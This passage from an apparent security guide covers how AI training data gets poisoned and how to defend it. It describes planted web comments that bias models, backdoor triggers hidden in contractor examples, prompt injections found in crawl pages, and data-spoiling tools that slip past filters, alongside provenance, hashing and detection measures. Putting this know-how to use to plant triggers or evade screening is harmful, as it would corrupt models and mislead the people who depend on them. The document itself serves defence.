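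Advertisements also put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that this text does not reach the corpus. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages, 93% were empty placeholders that a browser fills only when someone opens the page, and none contained a text advertisement. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, about three-quarters of the slots displayed their content in separate frames, which are not part of the page's text. The few slots with readable text contained Google's automatic suggestions or stray code, and nothing written by an advertiser. The officer can therefore ignore advertisements and concentrate on comments.

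### What planted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included planted comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model pairs of answers that differed only in the company favoured, and counted how often the model assigned the higher probability to the attacker's choice. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

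| Model | Clean data | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.1% of tokens poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, pre-trained | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| The same after instruction tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, pre-trained | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| The same after instruction tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. Here, the tuning data contained no poison, and training on it removed much of the bias, especially from the larger models. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift and the largest about 14%. The planted comments in these runs had labels marking the user's and the assistant's words. In runs without labels, the comments looked more like ordinary conversation, and the largest model's bias disappeared after instruction tuning.

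Instruction tuning still isn't a dependable defence, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three rounds of clean training. If a developer releases its pre-trained weights, anyone who uses them without further training would also get the full bias.

These experiments used far more poisoned text than 250 comments would contain. In the laboratory's corpus, 0.001% of the tokens would be 1.4 million, or about 28,000 comments of 50 tokens each. Placing that many would take around 21 million attempts on random pages at the estimated rate. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were also much longer than comments, at about 1,700 tokens each. An attacker could plausibly get 250 comments into a corpus, but neither team tested whether 250 short comments would change a model.

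### Removing or rewriting comments

The most direct control is to strip out comments when converting pages to plain text. WordPress, a program for running websites, appears on 85% of the pages with comment sections, so rules written for WordPress alone would cover most of them. The laboratory would lose some useful text, such as corrections below a tutorial. This also doesn't work for forums, where users' posts are the main content. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to forums that accept posts without an account.

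They also tested paraphrasing, which some developers already use to improve the quality of web text. A language model rewrote poisoned pages one paragraph at a time. Random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish remained in only 1.2% of the pages, but claims favouring one company remained in 65.3%. Paraphrasing therefore works best against text that looks strange. It also requires running a model over every page, and for 120 million documents that expense is hard to justify if poisoning is the only reason to do it.

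### Why a web crawl has no trusted original

A hash check at download relies on someone having seen the right file first, and a delayed snapshot relies on moderators to correct bad edits. A web crawl has no such earlier check and no moderators. *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a snapshot of 2.1 billion pages from 37.1 million registered domains, and no editor approved them. A difference between the old and new versions of a page is weak evidence of tampering, because an honest owner may rewrite the whole page between crawls.

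In 2025 Common Crawl announced a plan to publish hashes of its crawl data on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is difficult to alter. A matching hash would show that the data had not changed since it was hashed, but the page could already have contained planted text when the crawler arrived. Common Crawl also says it cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Planted text therefore stays in a published snapshot, and each laboratory has to filter it out itself.

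Waiting for someone to clean up a page is not a good defense, because unwanted text can stay online for a long time. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examines 9,676 Common Crawl pages containing prompt injections, which are instructions planted for AI systems that read the page. Among the pages with archived copies, 93% had such instructions three months earlier, and 65% had them a year earlier. If the laboratory accepted only pages whose text had not changed for three months, most of these would still get through. The figures may not hold for attempts to poison a future model, since the people behind them may behave differently from people who plant instructions for today's AI systems.

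The laboratory could also trust an item only if it appears on many different sites, as Carlini and colleagues suggest and NSA recommends for web-crawled data. For text, it would have to compare claims rather than wording, because sites seldom use the same words unless one has copied the other. For example, it could keep a page that states the dose of a medicine only if pages from two other owners state the same dose. The officer would have to define an independent source carefully, because ten newspapers that print the same agency report count as one source, and so do five websites with the same owner.

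Requiring a claim to appear on three sites instead of one only triples the number of sites an attacker must reach. It could remove much of the crawl's most useful content, since original reporting, specialist knowledge and text in less common languages often appear on only one site. The engineers would also need software that recognises when two pages make the same claim. Requiring agreement across sites is therefore practical for narrow subjects where a false statement could injure someone, but not for all 120 million documents.

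A site's popularity is easier to check but is a weaker signal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and much more common on those ranked below 100,000. But rates were high for job listings, shopping sites and web hosts, even among some of the most popular domains. Popular sites may also have open comment sections, so the officer should not exempt them from other checks.

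For the example laboratory, the officer restricts the crawl in four ways. Engineers may use only the text in the published snapshot and may not refetch pages from the live web. They strip comments, require agreement between sites on medicine doses and a few similar subjects, and choose at random from the pages that pass the filters. The laboratory needs 120 million documents, so even a single snapshot of 2.1 billion pages would let it discard about 94% of the pages.

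### Vetting suppliers by contract and sample

The other two sources come from companies that the laboratory can question and hold to a contract. RAND recommends vetting data vendors rigorously and checking that an organisation collects only valid and authorised data. The vetting should also cover each company's suppliers and subcontractors, because the archive may be trustworthy but accept articles from hundreds of publishers, and the staffing firm may pass work to another firm.

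For the licensed collection, the officer asks whether it includes reader comments, press releases or paid articles, since all of these let outsiders add text. The contract can exclude them. It can also require the archive to name its suppliers, deliver a fixed set of files and report any break-in that might have affected those files. The NSA suggests requiring formal certification that the data contains no known compromised material. A certificate is inexpensive and makes someone responsible for asking whether the data is compromised, but it cannot cover tampering the supplier has not discovered.

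The engineers can then compare a random sample with the publishers' copies. If all 300 articles in a sample match, the altered share of the collection is probably below 1%. That is good evidence against large-scale tampering, but almost 200,000 of 20 million articles could still have been altered.

Small numbers of poisoned documents are hard to find by sampling. If a share *s* of the documents is bad and reviewers read *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every bad one is about (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Suppose a writer at the staffing firm has poisoned 250 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%. Reading 600 examples at five minutes each takes 50 hours and gives reviewers a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. If the licensed collection contained 250 poisoned articles, reviewers would have to read about 240,000 articles to have the same chance, which would take 20,000 hours.

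A reviewer who sees a poisoned example must also recognise it, which for the "amber lantern" examples means knowing enough programming to spot the flaw in the code. The laboratory can make this attack harder by having one person write each question and using software to send it to a different writer, chosen at random, for the answer. A dishonest writer can still put the phrase in a question but no longer controls the answer. Even if two of the 40 writers conspired, and each wrote and answered 1,250 questions, they would answer only about 64 of each other's questions in total, on average. A writer could get around this by using a common word as the trigger and waiting for it to appear in other people's questions, so the reviewers still need to check the answers.

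The officer accepts the licensed collection on these contract terms. The contractor-written examples remain restricted. The laboratory uses them only after the sample review, and only if the staffing firm can identify who wrote each question and answer. The ratings apply only to the arrangements the officer examined, so if the archive adds a publisher or the staffing firm brings in another subcontractor, the officer has to rate that source again before the engineers accept the next delivery.

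## Recording where data came from and verifying that it is unchanged

Between delivery and training, several people and programs handle each document. A provenance record lists who supplied the document and which scripts altered it, and lets engineers check that the stored copy is still the one they approved. Engineers have to start the record when the document arrives, because they can't reliably reconstruct it later from the cleaned text.

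### Making a record for each document

A provenance check has five steps:

1. An engineer records the source, the date, the licence and the person who collected the file.
2. Software hashes the raw file before anyone converts or cleans it.
3. The engineer signs the hash together with the details from step 1.
4. Whenever a person or program changes the document, software saves the result as a new file and adds an entry to a log.
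5. Before training, software hashes the files again and checks the hashes and signatures against the log.

The NSA recommends storing every lasting change to the data as a new entry. Hashing the raw file before cleaning it gives engineers a fixed starting point. If they hashed only the cleaned text, they could not verify what a document originally said if a faulty script had deleted its minus signs. The digital signature has to cover the metadata as well as the text. Otherwise, someone could change the licence field from "no training" to "training allowed" without invalidating the signature.

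Here is an invented record for one article in the laboratory's licensed collection, with shortened hashes:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document number | 121,480,332 |
| Source | Commercial archive, delivery 3 |
| Original publisher and date | A farming magazine, 4 March 2019 |
| Received | 12 October 2026 |
| Licence | Archive contract: training allowed, republication forbidden |
| Collected by | Data engineer 2 |
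| Hash of the raw file | 7b1e04c9 |

The log then shows what happened to it:

| Entry | Event | Hash before | Hash after | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw file stored | None | 7b1e04c9 | Archive, data engineer 2 |
| 2 | Web page converted to plain text, script 3.2 | 7b1e04c9 | c04d91fa | Cleaning service |
| 3 | Author's email address removed, script 1.4 | c04d91fa | 2e88b7d0 | Cleaning service |
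| 4 | Article approved for training set 1 | 2e88b7d0 | 2e88b7d0 | Security officer |

If the stored article no longer has the hash 2e88b7d0, it has changed since entry 3. Scripts make most of the changes, so the cleaning service has its own key and an engineer signs each version of each script. A colleague can then rerun a script on some of the raw files and compare the hashes, if the script always gives the same output for the same input.

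Logging four steps for each of 140 million documents would take 560 million entries. The engineers can instead pack the documents into 1,400 files of 100,000 and log each step once per file, which takes 5,600 entries. A table inside each file holds the details of its documents.

Some fields will be empty because many web pages name no author or licence. NSA treats missing metadata as a security risk because it makes data hard to interpret. It advises checking records for completeness before training and filling gaps from trusted reference data. The laboratory's engineers should write "unknown" rather than guess, and mark any value they have inferred. The security officer can accept an unknown author, but should reject a document with no source or collection date because nobody could trace it.

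Photographs and recordings may arrive with content credentials, which are signed metadata showing a file's origin and edits. The NSA recommends using them but warns that they do not establish whether the content is true. Software that extracts plain text or resizes images may discard the credentials, so the engineers should check them before processing the files and copy the results into the laboratory's own record.

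### Hash lists and Merkle trees

The simplest way to protect a whole dataset is a hash list, which contains one hash for every document. The security officer signs the list once. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the laboratory's list would be about 4.5 gigabytes. The list shows which document has changed, but checking a single document against the signature requires the entire list.

A Merkle tree avoids this. Software hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until one hash is left. This last hash is the root, and the officer signs only that. For four documents, A to D, the calculation is:

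- *AB* = hash(hash(A), hash(B))
- *CD* = hash(hash(C), hash(D))
- *root* = hash(*AB*, *CD*)

To prove that C belongs to the signed set, the laboratory supplies C, hash(D) and *AB*. A verifier hashes C, combines the result with hash(D) to get *CD*, combines *CD* with *AB*, and compares the final value with the signed root. If C differs by even one character, the final value will not match the root.

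Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a proof for *n* documents needs about log₂ *n* of them (*Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, 2026). For 140 million documents, the proof contains about 28 hashes, or 896 bytes. A publisher could use it to confirm that the signed set contains the authorised version of an article, without the laboratory having to reveal any other document.

The hash tree can reveal changes only in the data that was hashed. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 street recordings. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars made the network mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The audio files were unchanged, so hashes of the audio alone would still have matched. The relabelled recordings were about a quarter of the truck recordings in the training data, so the result is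 weak evidence about large text collections.

Dahme therefore hashes each recording's label and identifier along with the audio, and the training program compares the root hash with the signed copy before loading any data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also includes the source, the licence and a hash identifying the preprocessing. The laboratory should do the same, particularly for the contractor-written examples, where someone could swap two answers without changing the wording of either.

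### Append-only logs

A signed root protects one version of a dataset. To protect the dataset's history, NSA recommends a signed append-only ledger, a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. One common design stores each entry's hash in the next entry. If someone alters entry 12, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 13.

An administrator with full control of the log could alter entry 12 and recompute every later hash. The laboratory can expose this by sending the latest hash each evening to someone the administrator does not control, such as the archive or an outside auditor. A rewritten log will not match the hashes already sent. Dahme suggests publishing the dataset's root for the same reason.

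Append-only storage can conflict with a duty to delete data, and the NSA accepts that developers may need to remove old material. The laboratory can delete an article's text but keep its hash and log entries. It then logs the deletion and signs a new root for the remaining documents.

### Why harmless changes fail the check

Even an extra space changes a file's hash, so checks that require an exact match reject many live web pages that nobody has tampered with. A page may show the current date or a different list of related articles each time it loads, so it can fail the check an hour after the first visit.

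Engineers can avoid some false alarms by standardising the text before hashing it, for example by using one character encoding and one kind of line break. They should also keep the raw file's hash, in case standardising hides a change that matters. For speech, *MerkleSpeech* (2026) uses perceptual fingerprints, which depend on how a recording sounds rather than on the exact bytes in the file. An attacker can exploit this tolerance of changed bytes, as with the looser fingerprints for images.

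Strict checks make more sense for the laboratory's own storage, where nobody should change a document without logging it. A mismatch there may only mean a disk failed or a program saved the file in a different encoding, but the engineers still need to find the cause before they use the file.

### Merged datasets and stolen keys

The laboratory's training set combines three sources. The engineers can build a Merkle tree for each source and join the three roots into one. This is better than shuffling everything together and signing only the result, because that signature would identify whoever merged the data but none of the suppliers. With separate trees, if the archive later reports a break-in, the engineers can pick out its 20 million articles and build a new set without them.

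The same article may appear in both the crawl and the licensed collection. Software that removes duplicates will delete one copy, but the record should list both origins, because the contract for the licensed collection may forbid uses that the web page does not mention. A laboratory that buys a dataset someone else has merged should ask for the original records, because a single licence and signature may cover hundreds of sources with different terms.

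The laboratory also needs to keep records of its signing keys. If an engineer loses a secret key, existing signatures can still be checked with the public key, and the laboratory issues a new key and logs the replacement. A stolen key is more dangerous because the thief can sign altered files and backdate them. The hashes held by outsiders show which entries existed before the theft, so the engineers can concentrate on checking the rest.

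The NSA encourages developers to use trusted certificate authorities, organisations that confirm who owns a public key and can announce that a key is no longer valid. The laboratory can make its signing keys harder to steal by keeping them in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key.

### What a valid record proves

If the hashes and signatures match, the holder of a particular key approved these exact documents and details. The details may still be false, because a supplier can copy articles from a website, claim to have written them and sign the claim. The record therefore does not replace comparing samples with the publishers' copies.

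The documents may also have been harmful from the start. If the dishonest writer signs 250 "amber lantern" examples on delivery, every later check that they are unchanged will pass, and the record of where they came from helps only after someone has discovered the phrase.

A signed dataset does not prove that the laboratory trained on all of it and nothing else. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its ledger protects the records but does not prove that the training was correct. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes that the trainer prove that every example in every batch came from the signed set. The basic Merkle proofs for the laboratory's corpus, at 896 bytes each, would take up about 125 gigabytes, more than a fifth of the size of the text. Most developers would probably settle for signed evidence from the system that ran the training.

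### Bills of materials and in-toto attestations

A model depends on data, software, settings and sometimes other models. An AI bill of materials lists all of these in machine-readable form. It extends the software bill of materials, which lets an organisation find every product that contains a faulty package. The laboratory's bill would include the roots of its three data sources, the version of its training framework, its settings and the hash of the finished weights.

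The main formats are CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for ordinary software and now have fields for AI. CycloneDX can list a dataset as a component with its own hashes and links. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX with fields for the conditions of access to the training data and for hashes of the model, its software container and its outputs.

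Software can fill in much of a bill of materials automatically. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that produces SPDX bills from development records, using a language model for the prose fields. In a preliminary test on eight projects, it was highly accurate on structured fields but did less well on prose. A person should therefore review any prose description of where the data came from.

In-toto, a framework for supply-chain security, records how parts were combined, which a list of parts does not show. It adds a signed attestation for each step, containing hashes of the step's input and output files. A separate plan sets out the permitted steps and who may sign for them. If the screening step's output hashes differ from the training step's input hashes, the data changed in between.

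*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what an attestation about training should cover: the data versions and sampling rules, the code, the software environment, the settings and random seeds, the processors, and the run's times, logs and outputs. It ties the attestation to the hash of the model file rather than to its name, so nobody can pass off a good record as belonging to a different model. The paper sets out a position and a plan for testing it, but has no results yet.

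### AIBoMGen: letting the platform write the record

A developer with something to hide can leave it out of a bill of materials. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, try to prevent this by having the training platform produce the bill. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings but cannot run any other code. The platform trains the model in an isolated software container and observes:

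- the input files
- the settings, such as the batch size and the number of passes over the data
- the container image and the computing resources used
- the finished model, its test results and the logs

It then hashes the files, signs an in-toto attestation and produces a signed CycloneDX bill of materials. Anyone with the public key can verify the bill's signature, or upload a file to see whether its hash matches the recorded one.

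Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to every recorded file. They support this with an analysis of possible attacks but give no detection rates. The claim is credible for files altered after the platform has hashed them, because the hashes would no longer match. Their analysis also identifies attacks that could succeed. A poisoned dataset in a valid format passes every check. An attacker who escapes from the container could interfere with training, and one who steals the platform's signing key could forge records.

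Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, on a single machine with a consumer graphics card. That added about 3% to a 13-second training job and less than 0.2% to one lasting nearly four minutes. These were small jobs, and hashing takes longer with more data. If one processor core hashes 500 megabytes a second, the laboratory's half-terabyte of text would take about 19 minutes, or 0.5% of a 64-hour run. Splitting the work across the 16 cleaning servers could make it much faster.

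The larger drawback is that the platform supports only approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression on tables and images, so the example laboratory could not use it to train a language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues restrict it deliberately because a developer who could run arbitrary code might bypass or falsify the recording. They describe the system as a proof of concept that is not ready for production.

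The laboratory could still apply the principle by requiring every training job to use an approved container and keeping the signing key in a separate service that the training code cannot reach. Researchers would then need approval for each new script. This could slow early experiments, but the delay matters less for the final run.

### TAIBOM and designs based on trusted hardware

AIBoMGen covers only the training step. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes linked records that run from the original datasets to the deployed system. Each dataset, piece of code, configuration and set of weights has its own signed hash and version. A record called a DataPack groups several training datasets and is linked to the training code and the resulting weights. Code records also list known security flaws, so a developer who learns of a flaw in a training package can look up every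 model that used the package.

Other designs use security hardware in the training machine, and Vandendriessche and colleagues describe three. Atlas uses Intel's trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a computation and can attest to what it runs. Laminator uses similar hardware to produce signed statements about a model's properties. AICert uses a security chip's measurements of the machine's start-up to link the dataset's hash and the settings to the finished weights.

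| Design | Who or what produces the evidence | Whom or what the checker has to trust | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The training platform | The platform's operator, software and key | Developers cannot run their own code |
| TAIBOM | Each organisation, for its own parts | Every organisation that signs | No procedure yet for withdrawing trust from a bad component |
| Atlas, Laminator and AICert | Security hardware | The hardware's maker and design | Special equipment and mostly non-standard records |

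Hardware evidence is most useful when the checker does not trust the company running the machines. Vandendriessche and colleagues point out that it raises costs and ties a developer to particular equipment, and that researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. They make these points while comparing such systems with their own, AIBoMGen, but they also suggest adding trusted hardware to it later so that developers could run more of their own code.

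Safronov and colleagues also favour their own design and offer no measurements. They argue that CycloneDX and SPDX lack formal signing for datasets. AIBoMGen produces signed CycloneDX bills of materials that contain dataset hashes, so developers using that format can already add much of the missing protection.

For datasets of many petabytes, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing hashes of a sample instead of the whole, but a sample could miss a small change. A random 1% sample of the documents has a 99% chance of omitting any particular altered one. If 250 documents are altered, the chance of including at least one rises to about 92%. The example laboratory can hash all its text in minutes, so it does not need to accept this risk.

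### How widely developers use these records

There seems to be no published count of how many AI developers keep signed bills of materials in 2026. Vandendriessche and colleagues say adoption is limited because of low awareness, immature tools and the work of keeping the records up to date. They cite a 2024 survey in which about half the respondents were familiar with even ordinary software bills of materials.

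Public documentation gives some idea of what such records would contain. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automated tool to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. Each model had more than 100 downloads. Because the tool generated the bills, they show how much information developers had published, not how many developers had written a bill themselves.

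| Information | Share of generated bills |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Meaningful description of the model | 0.22% |

Almost every bill had something in the description field, but it was usually only placeholder text. A customer who checked only whether the field was filled would have accepted nearly all of them. Several other fields, including the one for information about training, were empty in every bill. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect what the tool could extract.

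Even the 39.35% figure overstates how well provenance is documented, because a dataset's name does not show which version the developer used or whether anyone changed it. To verify a downloaded model's training data, a company would need hashes of the datasets and signed evidence that the model was trained on those files.

### Choosing a signature scheme

In 2025 NSA recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training data. Common schemes such as Ed25519 and ECDSA rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve, which would let an attacker work out the secret key from the public one. Dahme uses the term "harvest-now, forge-later" for an attack in which someone saves signed records today and forges convincing ones once such a computer exists. A laboratory may still need to show in ten years what it trained a model on, so its signatures must still be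 hard to forge then.

Quantum computers threaten hashes much less than signatures. According to Dahme, SHA-256 would remain secure enough that Merkle trees need no change. The laboratory only has to replace its signatures, and NIST has published the quantum-resistant schemes ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for this purpose. An ML-DSA signature at the middle security level is 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Signing all 140 million documents separately would therefore add about 463 gigabytes, while signing only the root of the Merkle tree adds about three kilobytes.

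Developers gained another reason to switch in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement named no algorithms, so the laboratory cannot tell whether the findings affect the signatures it uses now. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, though they had originally planned to take several years.

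On 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-DSA, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). The method beats earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and Anthropic still considers ML-DSA one of the strongest schemes available. But the company has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, the family of problems ML-DSA relies on. SLH-DSA is based on hash functions instead.

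The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the outside cryptographers who assessed the work recommend continuing the move to post-quantum schemes and combining schemes based on different mathematics. The laboratory could sign each root with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and require both signatures to pass, so a forger would have to break both schemes. The extra storage and computing would be negligible because there are only a few roots to sign.

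MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 2 December NSA advised operators of US national security systems to list every place where they depend on digital signatures and make sure they can replace the algorithms. For the laboratory, that list would include the archive's deliveries, the cleaning service, the log and the dataset roots. Each record should name its signature scheme. When the laboratory replaces a scheme, the officer should check the stored data against the old root and the copies held by outsiders, then sign the same root with the new scheme. Doing this while the old signatures are still trustworthy avoids having to establish the data's history again from other evidence.

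## Screening the data before it is used

A valid record shows that the stored text is what the engineers approved, but someone still has to decide what to approve. The example laboratory has 140 million documents and three data engineers, so software must do almost all the checking. Screening has three aims, and a missed document matters more for some aims than for others.

| Aim | What the software looks for | What one missed document can do |
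|---|---|---|
| Finding poison | Text meant to change the model's behaviour | Little alone, but a few hundred may create a simple backdoor |
| Removing secrets and personal data | Passwords, access keys, names, addresses | Expose an account or a person |
| Removing hazardous knowledge | Text that would help someone cause serious harm | Weaken the effect of the filtering slightly |

NSA calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe exact methods. It says developers should ideally be able to describe their filters and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filters work.

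### How the common filters work

Deduplication removes repeated text. Exact copies have the same hash, so they are easy to find. For near-copies, many pipelines use MinHash, which breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of words. The similarity of two documents, *J*, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. To estimate it, the software assigns every sequence a pseudo-random number and keeps each document's smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is *J*, so the share of matches across 100 different numberings is a good estimate of *J*.

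The laboratory's corpus contains almost 10¹⁶ possible pairs of documents, too many to compare. The software therefore divides each document's 100 numbers into 20 groups of five and compares two documents only if all five numbers match in at least one group. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − *J*⁵)²⁰, which is over 99.9% for documents with *J* = 0.8 and about 5% for those with *J* = 0.3. Deduplication limits an attacker who posts the same page many times, but it cannot catch text that a program generates anew for each visitor.

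Rule-based filters test easily counted features, such as a page's length, its share of symbols and how often its lines repeat. Learned quality classifiers are small models trained on examples of good and ordinary pages. They score each new page, and the pipeline keeps pages that score above a threshold. Both reject many low-quality pages, but a false statement can pass either if it is well written.

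Anomaly detectors convert each document into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and flag documents whose lists are far from the rest. The NSA recommends running these detectors before training to isolate poisoned data. The detectors work only if the poisoned documents are unusual, and they also tend to flag harmless documents on rare subjects or in less common languages.

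### Defective code that passes as real code

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested widely used filters on material that opponents of AI built to spoil training data. One source was Poison Fountain, a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can forward a crawler's requests to the service, which returns a newly written document each time.

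The team collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, and three researchers checked 322 of them by hand. They counted a document as defective if it contained a false fact, broken logic, or a call to a nonexistent or misused software function. They found that 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text was defective. The team then ran all the collected code through the public filtering pipeline behind StarCoder2, a model for writing programs. Of the Poison Fountain code, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered real code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Among the hand-checked documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, so the pipeline had removed few of the defective documents.

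Results for text varied more between pipelines. The table shows how much of each kind of text survived three public ones.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The crawl's figures are low partly because only 28.1% of it was in English. The genuine documentation is a better comparison because most Poison Fountain text is written in that style. The FineWeb pipeline kept far more of the poison than of the documentation, and most of the poison it removed failed a single rule about the characters in a page's words. Learned classifiers did no better. The classifier used for DCLM rated 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

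These filters check a document's form, not whether it is correct. In another test, Zhang and colleagues generated meaningless text and varied only the page format. The share that passed the FineWeb pipeline ranged from none to 91.9%, depending on the format. They also tested three published poisoning attacks that other researchers had shown to affect models. The pass rates of the poisoned documents and their clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

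Six language models did poorly at checking for errors when Zhang and colleagues gave them the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the humans themselves.

Code is easier to screen than prose because engineers can run it. The laboratory can run each program in the contractor-written examples in an isolated container, confirm that every function it calls exists, and compare its output with the expected answer. These checks would catch many of Poison Fountain's errors. They would probably miss the flaw in the "amber lantern" examples, whose code still gives the expected answer, so the laboratory should also run a security scanner.

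### How much of this material reaches training data

Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents from eight web addresses publicly identified as serving the output of such tools. They found 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses in the crawls from January to June 2026. Most came from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and only 14 came from Poison Fountain.

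The team then searched FineWeb, a released training dataset built from Common Crawl. They found one Nepenthes page in the two crawls they scanned, which contributed more than 443 million documents to FineWeb. The page is evidence that such material can get through, but not that it has harmed a model, because one page is a tiny amount and Nepenthes exists mainly to waste crawlers' time. The team did not train a model on the output. Poison Fountain's code would also have to reach public code repositories before a pipeline like StarCoder2's could collect it.

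All three addresses had appeared in public posts, so the laboratory's engineers can exclude known sources of this material by address, without having to recognise the text. They would still miss private copies of the tools.

### Detectors designed to find unusual or poisoned examples

Two papers from September 2026 give very different impressions of how well detection works. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean mathematics questions and answers. They ran each of three anomaly detectors on the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together. They also had a language model judge each complete pair, making ten tests in all.

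Five of the ten tests found no poisoned examples. The best one, which used only the answers, caught 39% of the poisoned examples, but 63% of the examples it flagged were clean. The language model caught 4%. The poisoned examples were ordinary questions on the right subject, with no nonsense or harmful content, so there was little in them that the tests could detect.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) screens datasets of images paired with text for patterns that poisoned examples share and an attacker cannot easily avoid. A small group of poisoned examples has to push the model in the same direction to have any effect, so the examples should have something in common even if each looks normal by itself. TraceGuard checks whether examples with similar images also have similar text, looks for phrases that recur across the dataset, and tests whether deleting a phrase makes the text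 fit its image better. It then ranks the examples in several ways, looks for those near the top of more than one ranking, and uses what they share to decide which to remove.

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best older filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against a model trained on data filtered by TraceGuard. In another case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the attack still worked 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than with no filtering.

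The two results are compatible because Furukawa and Oprea tested general-purpose detectors on text that resembled the text around it, whereas Li and colleagues designed their detectors around traces that poisoning leaves in image-text data. Furukawa and Oprea's experiment is closer to the situation of a laboratory that trains only on text.

### What a 5.4% false-positive rate costs

Suppose that TraceGuard's average rates applied to the example laboratory's corpus and that an attacker had planted 250 poisoned documents in it:

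- poisoned documents left: 250 × (1 − 0.984) = 4
- clean documents removed: about 140,000,000 × 0.054 = 7.6 million

Four documents would probably be too few for even a simple backdoor. However, only about one in 31,000 of the removed documents would be poisoned. People would need 21,000 hours to check them all at ten seconds each, so the engineers would have to discard them unread. They could replace the crawl pages with others from the same snapshot, but they would lose about 1.1 million articles that the laboratory had paid to license.

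The real results could be much worse. TraceGuard relies on comparing images with text, and a plain web page doesn't have both. The poison in the laboratory's data would also be far scarcer, at 0.00018% of the documents. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoned share for one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four shares they tested below 5%. In one test, attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked reduced its detection rate to 12.67%.

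The rate of false alarms also depends on the dataset. TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the data in unpoisoned datasets that came from a single source, and 20% in an unpoisoned dataset that mixed several sources. The laboratory's corpus is also a mixture, and at a 20% rate TraceGuard would remove 28 million documents.

Detection is more practical for the 50,000 contractor-written examples. If 250 were poisoned and the best detector in Furukawa and Oprea's experiment performed as it did there, it would flag about 740 examples, 97 of them poisoned. Reviewers could read all 740 in 62 hours. A random sample of the same size would contain only about four poisoned examples. Confirming one poisoned example would lead the security officer to the rest of that writer's work. A detector can therefore help choose what people read even when it is too unreliable to delete anything by itself.

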